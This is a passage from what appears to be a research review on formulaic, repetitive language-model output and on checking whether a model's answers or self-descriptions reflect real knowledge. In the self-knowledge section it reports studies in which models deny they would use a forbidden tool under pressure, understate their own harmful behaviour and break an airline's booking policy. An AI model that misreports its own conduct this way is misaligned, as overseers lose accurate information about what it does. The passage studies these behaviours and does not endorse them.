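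The tasks and models differ as well. An essay on a historical event leaves room for added detail, and newer models may know more, but listing unusual uses for a shoe depends much less on knowledge. The newest model in the claims study came out in August 2025, almost a year before the newest in the creative one. The creative trend also doesn't extend to every kind of open question. Parikh's census, in which models agreed more than people did in 18 of 20 categories, found no clear overall trend across releases once it compared similar models.

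Neither study measured how many factual claims different models share, or how that number has changed. Pooling several models' claims for each release period would show whether each model's wider range also gives the public as a whole a wider range of information.

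## Detecting formulaic wording and structure

Self-BLEU measures how much a set of texts repeats its wording, but it doesn't show which wording is repeated, and it misses patterns that recur with different words. To find formulaic text, researchers count specific features, from single phrases to the sequence of moves in a whole reply. Counting moves catches repetition that phrase counts miss, but ignores more of the content.

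### Words and phrases

The simplest method compares how often a phrase occurs in model text and in similar human text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built two collections of model text for such comparisons, one English and one Czech. For the English collection, they took 500 passages from BE21, a corpus of British writing from before ChatGPT. They gave models the first 500 words of each passage and asked for a continuation in the same style. The rest of the passage, about 1,500 words, is the human continuation used for comparison.

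"A testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the models' text and never in BE21. The shorter "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in the models' text and 7 times in BE21. BE21 has only about a million words, so people could use the longer phrase up to about 3 times per million words without it appearing there. Even at that rate, the models would use it more than 50 times as often.

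The phrase was rare or absent in base models and common in post-trained models from several companies, which suggests that it came from post-training. It is an extreme example, though. Milička and colleagues picked it because many ChatGPT users already knew it.

A phrase's rate per million words can mislead when one text repeats the phrase many times. In the Czech collection, one of the ten most frequent four-word sequences was "proti proti proti proti" ("against against against against"). It occurred 1,017 times because Gemini 1.5 Pro kept repeating the word in a single text. Counting how many texts contain a phrase avoids this problem.

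Lists of telltale words also go out of date. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 recent models 112 writing tasks and compared their output with emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages that people wrote before ChatGPT. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did in any of these four kinds of writing, though it might still overuse them in others, such as academic prose.

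The em dash was the only item on the list with a large gap between models and people everywhere. Models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while people used at most 0.04. Part of that gap may be typographical, since people rarely typed the character in tweets and office emails.

Measuring the range of vocabulary does not detect stock phrases either, because a text can use many different words and still open with the same sentence as the previous text. In all 72 comparisons of a model with human writing for the same task type, the model's vocabulary was more varied.

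### Character names in fiction

Names are easy to count, and models repeat them heavily. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, with requests as plain as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" (in 51% of stories), "keeper" (48%) and the name "Elias" (26.5%).

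The researchers chose the 11 words from the stories themselves, so a high total was likely. The comparison with human fiction is more informative. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often per million words in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 published novels, a difference far too large to result from picking the most common words.

A fixed list of names will miss any that models start to use often after the list is made. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore uses the match rate, which needs no list. Here, the match rate is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name.

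They applied this to stories by 20 models in four languages. The average match rate was 7.3%, about what a model would get by picking at random from 14 equally likely names. On average, a model gave its most common name to 21 to 23% of its characters, whether or not the prompt told it to avoid clichéd names.

The researchers then banned each model's 20 most common names. Matches on those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, so the ban would look almost completely successful if a detector searched only for them. But other names began to repeat. Gemma, for example, called 44 characters "Hemlock". Matches on names outside the banned lists reached 1.4%, the highest of the eight strategies tested. Mozo Quesada and colleagues emphasise this displacement, but the overall match rate still fell by about three quarters. The names also became stranger. In the English stories, the share that appear in US birth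 records fell from 52% to 20%.

The study lacks a direct human baseline. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named "Leo", compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register. But fiction writers don't name characters the way parents name children, and nobody has yet calculated the same match rate for short stories written by people.

### Sentence patterns

Exact matching misses repeated phrases if their wording differs even slightly. Roongta and colleagues measured repeated openings by comparing the first five words of each answer, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" counted as different. Matching longer sequences has the same problem. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which models produced new sequences of more than six words more often than people did, even though their shorter sequences were less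 original.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, look for repeated grammar instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A program labels every word in a collection of texts with its part of speech, such as adjective or singular noun.
2. It counts every sequence of labels of a chosen length, between four and eight.
3. It keeps the 100 most frequent sequences, which are the templates.
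4. It calculates the share of texts that contain at least one template, and the number of templates per word.

Three invented sentences show what this catches and what it misses.

| Sentence | Parts of speech |
|---|---|
| The novel is a tender portrait of grief. | determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, noun |
| The knife is a sharp piece of steel. | determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, noun |
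| Grief fills every page of this tender novel. | noun, verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun |

Each sentence has eight words and therefore three overlapping sequences of six. The first two sentences share all three, although one is about a book and the other about a knife. The first and last make nearly the same point but have no sequence in common.

Any large collection has 100 most frequent sequences, and many of them are just ordinary English. A template count therefore means little without human texts for comparison. Shaib and colleagues had nine models write summaries of film reviews, news and medical evidence, and compared them with summaries by people. These are the results for templates of six words:

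| Subject | Human summaries with a template | Model summaries with a template | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
| News | 36% | 83–97% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 67–100% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

The first pair of columns exaggerates the difference, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. In film reviews, three of the nine models used barely more templates per word than people did. The difference is more convincing in news, where models used about two to three times as many per word. In reviews of medical evidence, seven of the nine models used fewer per word than people did, because people write such reviews to a set form.

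In tests on one model, OLMo-7B, changing the temperature and related sampling settings made almost no difference to how often templates appeared. Between 96% and 98% of its film summaries contained a template at every setting tested. A higher temperature can swap one adjective for another, but the template stays the same as long as the new word is also an adjective.

Later studies support the finding for news and help explain it. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) analyses news text with a formal grammar of English, which identifies whole constructions instead of short runs of labels. People used more diverse constructions than every model tested, older or newer. They also used constructions that attribute a claim to somebody, such as "Critics said…", more often than the models did.

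*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) examines how much a text repeats the grammar of the passage before it. Post-trained models overlapped with that passage more than people did, but they were no more likely than people to reuse a construction because it had just appeared. This suggests that the overlap occurs because the models favour certain constructions regardless of what came before.

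### The order of moves

Two replies can share no phrases and few sentence patterns but still follow the same plan. The study of empathic replies by Gueorguieva and colleagues measured this by labelling what each part of a reply does. It distinguishes ten tactics, shown here with invented examples:

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | I'm so sorry. |
| Validation | V | Anyone would feel that way. |
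| Paraphrasing | P | You've lost your dog and can't face work. |
| Empowerment | E | You can get through this. |
| Reappraisal | R | It wasn't your fault. |
| Advice | A | Talk to your manager. |
| Information | I | Grief often disturbs sleep. |
| Self-disclosure | not in the template | I lost my cat last year. |
| Questioning | not in the template | How are you sleeping? |
| Assistance | not in the template | I can come over tonight. |

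With one letter for each tactic, a reply becomes a short string, and repeats of a tactic in a row count once. The researchers then described the models' usual plan as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "optional". The pattern has to start at the beginning of the reply. Here is how it fits an invented reply to someone whose dog has died:

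| Text | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | X | `X?` |
| You lost Biscuit on Sunday and can't face work. | P | `[PV]+` |
| That makes complete sense. | V | `[PV]+` |
| Ask your manager for a few days off. | A | `[AIP]+` |
| Many employers allow leave for this. | I | `[AIP]+` |
| It will get easier. | R | `[VXER]+` |
| Try writing down a favourite memory. | A | `[AIP]+` |
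| You did all you could for Biscuit. | E | `[VXER]+` |
| Call a friend tonight. | A | `[AIP]+` |

The reply becomes XPVAIRAEA, which matches the whole template without using the optional `[XE]?`. A reply that began "I lost my cat last year" would not match the template's first move.

In the first study, three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields replied to 101 Reddit posts, and human coders labelled the tactics. In the second, three newer models replied to 1,000 posts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the tactics. The human replies in the second study were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words.

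| Writers | Replies that fit the opening, up to the first `[AIP]+` | Replies that fit the full template |
|---|---|---|
| Models, first study | 88–92% | 83–90% |
| People with psychology training | 61% | 40% |
| Models, second study | 62–88% | 60–83% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% |

The last column also includes shorter replies that end partway through the template, if everything in them fits. The researchers developed the template on the first study's replies, so the second study is the better test. In that study, models matched the template less often, but the gap between models and people grew.

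After the opening, the template accepts its seven tactics in any order, because it alternates between two groups of letters, `[AIP]` and `[VXER]`, that together include all seven. A reply that matches the opening can fail to fit only if it discloses something personal, asks a question or offers help before the template is complete. The study is therefore good evidence that models open in the same way and leave out the same three tactics, but much weaker evidence that they follow a set sequence through the rest of the reply.

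Because the template describes what models do, the low figures for people show that they write differently from models, but not how much they differ from one another. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit comments included self-disclosure, a tactic that no model used in the first study. A template designed for Reddit comments might fit many of them. The instructions also mattered, because the people in the first study were told to write as a close friend, while the models were told to act as a peer supporter.

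Labelling is another source of error. In the first study, agreement between the coders was fairly good, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for a reply of about 11 moves, one coder's sequence needed an average of 3.7 changes to match another's. Claude's labels scored 0.70 overall against the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

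500 people rated the replies from the first study for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who wrote them. The human replies averaged 3.71 and the three models' replies 4.14 to 4.20. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest the template as one reason for the models' higher ratings, but the study does not show that it caused them. The models' replies differed from the human ones in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary the template alone. A first check would be to compare the ratings of the 40% of human replies that fit the template with those of the 60% that don't. An experiment could then give raters the same advice in different orders.

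### Judging the whole text

Readers often call a text "slop" without counting anything. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to find out what they mean by it. They asked 19 people who work with language, including writers, linguists and philosophers, to define the term, and sorted the answers into three themes with seven kinds of fault:

- Information utility: too little substance for the length (density), or content that does not serve the purpose (relevance).
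- Information quality: false claims (factuality), or a slanted or missing point of view (bias).
- Style quality: repetition and templates (structure), poor organisation (coherence), or unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language (tone).

Formulaic writing is therefore only one of the seven. A text can be slop because it is wrong or irrelevant, however unusual its wording.

Three professional copy-editors then annotated news articles and short answers to search queries. For each text, they decided whether it was slop overall, then marked the faulty passages and named the faults. They agreed fairly well on where the problems were. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked.

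The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across the three pairs of editors. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is much rarer than the other, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21.

Agreement on individual faults, measured by AC1, was highest for factuality (0.75) and bias (0.73) and lowest for structure (0.15), the category that contains repetition and templates. Perhaps formulaic writing is hard to judge one text at a time, because an editor who reads a single article cannot tell whether others begin the same way.

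All seven faults predicted whether a text was labelled slop. Relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors across all the texts, and factuality and structure were the strongest for the short answers. Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to be labelled slop, with a correlation of 0.63. This may overstate how well the faults explain the label, because an editor who had just called a text slop might have looked harder for problems.

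Automatic measures matched the editors' judgments poorly. The best one used only grammatical features, such as how deeply clauses nest, and did better than measures of vocabulary. Given one text the editors had called slop and one they had not, it ranked the slop text higher 64 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors, but their agreement with the human labels was no better than chance (kappa between −0.01 and 0.03). They labelled only 3 to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it found something wrong in about as many articles as the editors did (80% against 82%), but it rarely marked the same passages.

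This failure is partly due to the labels. The editors themselves disagree about them, so no judge can match them closely, and a kappa near zero does not show that the models are worse at this than another editor would be. A clearer fault is that the models rarely label anything as slop.

Adding up separate counts does not produce a dependable overall score. Roongta and colleagues combined excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock constructions into one score. When they changed the weights at random 500 times, Mistral Large had the worst score in 97% of the trials, but no trial reproduced the original ranking of all 18 models. Their website also ranks the models with a second formula that includes visitors' votes, and the two rankings correlate at only 0.21. The researchers recommend reporting the four measures separately, which avoids having to choose weights.

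### Formulaic text and machine authorship

Detecting machine authorship is a different task from detecting formulaic writing, because it can use any feature that distinguishes model text from human text, whether or not that feature involves repetition. Em dashes can be a clue to machine authorship, for example, but a text full of them is not necessarily formulaic. Legal notices and letters of condolence are formulaic whether a person or a model writes them. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues do not claim that their templates can detect AI text. A rule that treated a template as a sign of machine authorship would have flagged 83% of the human-written medical reviews in their data.

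The empathy template would have a similar problem. Suppose a detector flagged every reply that fits the template in a pool with equal numbers of human and model replies. People would have written about a third of the flagged replies at the first study's match rates, but about 8% at the second study's. The detector's accuracy would therefore depend heavily on who wrote the human replies, and it would wrongly flag replies by people with psychology training far more often than those by Reddit commenters.

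Authorship detectors are also unsuited to measuring style. Roongta and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on a sample of their models' texts, and every text got the same score. Identical scores may be correct for authorship, since models wrote all the texts, but they cannot show which model writes the most formulaic prose. Roongta and colleagues also cite Miklian and Katsos, who found that the features that distinguish AI text from human text do not necessarily predict which human texts readers will accuse of being machine-written.

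Even a rise in shared phrases over time is weak evidence that people are using AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. On average, 0.39% of distinct four-word phrases appeared in more than one paper in the editions from 2009 to 2020. The share was between 0.42% and 0.45% in each of the next five years. However, the rise began in 2021, three editions before authors could have used chatbots, and the share returned to 0.39% in 2026, when chatbot use was probably most widespread. The researchers also had to correct the count because the publisher's production practices had affected it.

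## Telling a generic answer from a correct one

An answer can be true or false whether its wording is stock or original. People who judge answers can mistake agreement among them for proof of truth, or mistake an answer that would suit almost anyone for proof that the model understands their case. They can avoid both mistakes by working out what the model would probably have answered if it had known nothing about the matter.

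### Estimating confidence by asking again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. If someone asks ten times for the year of a minor treaty and gets ten different years, there isn't much reason to trust any of them. Counting each wording as a separate answer would exaggerate the disagreement, though, because "1848" and "It dates from 1848" mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures uncertainty over meanings rather than over wordings.

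Their method draws several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same. As in Wright and colleagues' count of claims, two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the share pᵢ of the answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the logarithm of the effective number of different answers. For ten samples, it works out as follows:

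| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 0 | 1 |
| Seven, two and one | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 10 |

The method is designed to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the typical symptom as a model answering the same factual question in incompatible ways. The method is not designed to detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

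Agreement between samples raises the odds that an answer is right if the model's mistakes are scattered. But a model that has thoroughly learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten samples, and its semantic entropy will be zero. This limit is easy to forget when using the score. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, for example, describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree, and recommends the method as a "safety gate in clinical workflows".

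### When every sample is the same

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) examined how often this problem arises with post-trained models. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" Liu drew ten short answers to each question and checked whether semantic entropy could separate wrong answers from right ones.

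The usual measure for this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If all ten samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Every comparison between such questions is a tie, so the AUROC on them is exactly 0.5.

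This happened on 40% of the questions. Liu compared semantic entropy with token entropy, the average uncertainty in the next-token probabilities over a single answer. A model can produce the same sentence every time and still assign lower probabilities to some words than to others.

| Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers in one group (40%) | 0.500 | 0.603 |
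| Answers in several groups (60%) | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| All questions | 0.548 | 0.599 |

Token entropy is only a slight improvement. Its AUROC of 0.603 means that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one about 60% of the time. When Liu asked the model whether its own answers were true, its output was "yes" for about 90% of them, although only about 42% were correct. The AUROC for this method was 0.427, which is worse than guessing.

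The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 40% depends a lot on how Liu grouped the answers. The main method compares pairs of neighbouring characters and merges two answers if they share at least 40% of the distinct pairs. "It is safe to eat" and "It is not safe to eat" share 16 of their 19 distinct pairs, or 84%, so the method would merge them even though they contradict each other.

Other methods gave very different figures. On a subset of 200 questions, the character method put all ten answers in one group for 28.5%. Models that judge whether one answer implies the other, as semantic entropy normally requires, did so for only 6 to 9%. Grouping by embedding similarity gave 79% on the full set. When Liu ran two encoders on the same 50 questions, they produced single groups for 78% and 92%. The encoders hardly agreed on which questions had more groups, with a correlation of 0.03. This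 suggests that the counts for individual questions are mostly noise, though Liu counts it as independent confirmation.

Answer length and choice of model matter just as much. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers formed a single group from 32% to 8%. Across post-trained models, the share ranged from 0.5% to 28.5%. Liu attributes this spread partly to differences in preference optimisation. All the models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and ran at reduced numerical precision.

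Uniform answers also do not explain every failure Liu reports. With the implication-based grouping, semantic entropy scored only 0.50 to 0.51, even though more than 90% of the questions had several groups of answers. The grouping models often treated paraphrases as different answers, which would add noise to the score. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the largest grouping model runs from 0.42 to 0.59. When Liu used longer answers from Mistral 7B, one of the less repetitive models, semantic entropy reached 0.639.

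Token entropy gave better results on mathematics. On 500 school problems, its AUROC was 0.724, and keeping only the more certain half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping the shorter half raised accuracy to 96.0%, and adding token entropy to length brought almost no improvement. Longer solutions probably indicate harder problems, so these results give little evidence about whether the model can detect its own errors.

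High semantic entropy is still a useful warning, but interpreting low semantic entropy requires testing the model on questions with known answers, to find out how often it is right when all its samples agree. It could be right 95% of the time on capital cities and 50% of the time on popular misconceptions, even though the entropy is zero in both cases.

### Agreement between models

Asking other models can catch an error that one model always repeats, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as one model's answer.

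Real models fall somewhere in between. The best current evidence, from Blandfort and Pawar, suggests that models tend to do badly in the same subjects. Their study of self-descriptions included a test with 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. Across the subjects held back for testing, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models.

This does not show that models choose the same wrong answers. Two models could each miss eight of the 20 questions on a subject without missing any of the same ones. A direct test would count how often two models pick the same wrong option on questions they both miss. With four options, they would match by chance one time in three, or more often if one wrong option is especially tempting.

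Models can agree on an answer that is wrong for most of them. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would use a forbidden tool under pressure, and every model gave practically the same answer, that it never would. In the held-out scenarios, this was true of three of the twelve versions tested. The other nine understated their actual rate by an average of 42 percentage points.

### A description that fits everyone

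People mistook generic answers for knowledge of the case long before language models existed. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the American psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handing each of them the same written sketch as a description of their own personality. The students rated how well it described them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

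Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book. Two examples are that the reader tends to be self-critical and that the reader has a lot of unused ability. The tendency to accept such statements as personal insight is now called the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect.

The statements may well have been true of the students, but the students were wrong to treat this as evidence that the test worked. It would have been better to ask whether a student's own sketch fitted better than one written for somebody else. Since every student had the same sketch, there would have been no difference.

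### Do models know how they behave?

Blandfort and Pawar's swap test applies this reasoning to language models. Even an accurate self-description may only show that a model knows how AI assistants usually behave.

The study covers six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each leading model was tested with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all. The nine evaluations test for behaviours that include lying under pressure, demographic bias, breaking an airline's booking policy and choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points.

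Each evaluation measures a model's behaviour under several conditions. For example, one evaluation tests how often a model abandons correct answers when users push back, with each academic subject as a condition. A model might give in on 10% of history questions and 40% of physics questions. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions, so a model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

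Even perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance error. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 70%, its score on a 20-question test will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore calculated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation, the correlation a perfect predictor would achieve. To do this, they simulated pairs of repeated measurements and took the square root of the correlation between them. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a prediction that scores 0.40 is at half the ceiling. They left out cases where the measurements were too noisy or the model's behaviour never varied.

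The table shows the average correlations on the held-out conditions.

| What the model sees | Its answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' average answer about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Answers clearly improve, from 0.04 to 0.24, when the model sees the exact questions. The other two columns show that answers about AI agents in general do at least as well with the same information, so the rise does not by itself show that self-knowledge emerges once the question is specific enough. Based on these data, asking a model about itself could give an advantage of at most about 0.03.

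The 0.35 is less damaging than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, and an average varies less than a single answer. The one-to-one swap is the fairer comparison, and there a model's own answers had an advantage of only 0.02. The best predictor of a model's behaviour didn't use models' answers at all. It was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.53.

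When asked about "AI agents in general", the model may have imagined its own response and reported that, because the description of the situation still addressed it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models by rewriting everything around the test questions in the third person. The correlation was 0.37 when the final question was about the model itself and 0.38 when it was about a generic assistant.

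Models also showed no special access to their own behaviour when given records of it. A model given its own measured rates on some conditions scored 0.19 when predicting the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, scored 0.28 with the same records. When the smaller models read one another's records, they predicted other models as well as they predicted themselves.

After the researchers removed what the other models' average behaviour predicted, a model's answers about itself still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour. This remaining correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, or a careful reading of the test questions that would help predict any model's behaviour. The study also cannot fully distinguish a model's ignorance of its faults from deliberate denial of them.

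### Where a null result means little

If Forer's students had all had the same personality, one sketch might have been the best possible description of each. To check how far models differ, Blandfort and Pawar calculate the share of a model's reliable variation that is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. On the accuracy evaluation, r averaged 0.83. If the ceiling were 0.85, the share would be 1 − (0.83 / 0.85)², or about 5%, which is close to the reported 4%. Even perfect self-knowledge would hardly improve predictions on this evaluation, so a null result is almost inevitable.

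The evaluation of demographic bias is a more informative test of self-knowledge than the one on breaking airline policy, even though less of its reliable variation is specific to the model (about 76%, compared with 97%). It has 33 held-out comparisons, while the airline evaluation has only seven held-out conditions. The model making the prediction also sees everything it will respond to, whereas in the airline evaluation it sees only the start of a long conversation. On demographic bias, the model's answers about itself and about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

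Size and reasoning made no detectable difference. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the leading models' self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### A flattering bias

Naming the model in the question did change its answer in one consistent way. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap averaged 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On the accuracy evaluation, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

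A flattering answer can be more accurate than an unflattering one. When models saw only a description of the test that rewards wrong answers with points, they understated their own rate by 2 percentage points on average. Their estimate for AI agents in general was 31 points above their own actual rate. On most of the harmful behaviours, though, the answer about agents in general was closer to the truth. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than their planned comparisons.

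### Can training add self-knowledge?

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict how much more readily they endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". For Llama 3.3, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour on new topics rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

However, the training changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. In Llama 3.3, the tendency shifted by an average of 27 percentage points, so records from before the training no longer described it well. Researchers who test such a model have to measure its behaviour again after training.

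The improvement also did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. On demographic bias, Llama 3.3's correlation rose by 0.22 after training, but only 0.09 of that could count as new self-knowledge. Training had also made Llama 3.3 more typical, so the other models' average behaviour predicted it better than before, by 0.13.

A different kind of training taught models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama 3.3's accuracy on these predictions rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of how it behaves across situations hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting its next response is apparently a separate skill from describing how it tends to behave.

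### Giving a model its own description

A model's self-description could contain information that a percentage does not capture. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) therefore tested whether the description is good enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. The title refers to a quine, a computer program that prints its own code.

Ten models made 110 choices between pairs of options, such as whether to use a rounded or an exact figure in a headline. Each model also wrote descriptions of itself. The researchers then put a description into the prompt of another model, or of a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, and had that model make the same choices. They scored how closely these choices matched the original choices of the model that wrote the description. A score of 1 means identical choice probabilities on every question, and 0 means always choosing the opposite option.

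| Text in the prompt | Fresh copy of the author | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Only a generic instruction | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Unrelated prose, about 500 words | 0.943–0.954 | 0.883 |
| The author's self-description, about 500 words | 0.918 | 0.875 |
| A list of the author's answers | 0.946–0.960 | 0.955–0.960 |

The self-description did not bring other models' choices closer to those of the model that wrote it, and it moved that model further from its own usual choices. Longer descriptions, paraphrases and instructions to play the part did not help. A prompt can make one model choose like another, as it did when it included a list of the other model's answers, but this is an easy test because the list answers the same questions.

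Babu and colleagues checked whether the other models could follow a description and not just a list. They gave models short written policies with definite preferences, such as caution and respect for authority, and asked them to describe themselves while following the policy. Those descriptions raised other models' scores by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself did (0.198). On the same questions, ordinary self-descriptions changed the score by −0.010. Models can therefore act on a description that specifies preferences, though in this check the model writing the description could simply restate the policy in its prompt.

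The researchers also tested whether it mattered which model had written the self-description. If a description captured what is distinctive about model A, it should bring a reader closer to A than a description of model C would. The difference was only 0.006. In 96 comparisons, the reader moved further towards the true author than towards another model 46 times, and guessing would give 48. Each reader responded in much the same way whichever model had written the description.

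The descriptions contained very little that would let a reader predict these choices. They may still be true, because a model could describe its values accurately in 500 words and never mention how it would treat a figure in a headline.

### Testing an answer by changing the case

The same controls can test other answers that claim knowledge of a case, such as a diagnosis, a business plan or a review of a research paper. There are four steps:

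1. Change the subject. Ask the same question about a typical case, without giving the details of this one.
2. Substitute an answer from another source, such as one written for a different case, and check how well it fits this case.
3. Compare with the average case by counting how often each statement is true of similar cases.
4. Credit the answer only with the amount by which it does better than these comparisons.

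Suppose a model reviews a study of 40 nurses, which reports that night shifts harm memory. Three of the review's four criticisms are true, so it looks 75% accurate.

When asked to criticise a typical study of sleep and memory, the model again mentions the small sample, the brief limitations section and the lack of effect sizes. It could have made those comments without seeing the paper.

The model has also reviewed ten other studies of sleep and memory, making four criticisms of each. Of those 40 criticisms, 22 are also true of the nurse study. A review of one of the other studies would therefore be 55% accurate on average if applied to the nurse study, and the model's actual review of the nurse study is only 20 percentage points better.

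Checking the four original comments against the ten other papers shows where that advantage comes from. Each comment scores 1 if it is true of its own paper and 0 if it is false, and the excess in the table is that score minus the share of the other papers for which the comment is true.

| Comment | True of the nurse study? | True of the other papers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample is small. | Yes | 8 of 10 | 0.2 |
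| The limitations section is too brief. | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |
| The authors report no effect sizes. | No | 6 of 10 | −0.6 |
| Night nurses took the memory test after a shift, and day nurses took it before one. | Yes | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |

The average excess is 0.175, and all of it comes from the comment about the timing of the test. The other three comments are less accurate here than for a typical paper in the group. The timing comment also matters most, because it offers another explanation for the result. The night nurses may have done worse simply because they were tired when they took the test.

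Details can make a generic comment look specific. "With only 40 nurses, the sample is small" mentions the nurses but makes the same criticism as "the sample is small". Before checking a comment against another paper, the tester should replace such details with that paper's own. It also helps if the checkers do not know which paper a review was for, since Forer's students rated a sketch they believed was about them.

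The comparison papers should cover a similar subject but have different faults. If they were about bridge design, any mention of sleep would look like insight. Even the best comment would have an excess of zero if they were ten near-copies of the nurse study with the same flaw in timing.

Repeating the review would not replace these checks. If the model wrote ten more reviews of the nurse study and mentioned the small sample in each, the comment would have low semantic entropy, but so would the same comment about most of the other papers. Asking other models would not help much either if they also criticise sample size by habit.

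The excess measures knowledge of the case, which is only part of what makes a comment useful. The sample of nurses is too small, and the authors should still fix it.

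## How human ratings reward familiar answers

If raters like familiar text, preference optimisation will make a model produce more of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this happens because of typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. They base the idea on psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them often, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Such a bias could help explain why raters found formulaic replies to people seeking support more empathic than human replies.

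### How a small bias becomes a repeated answer

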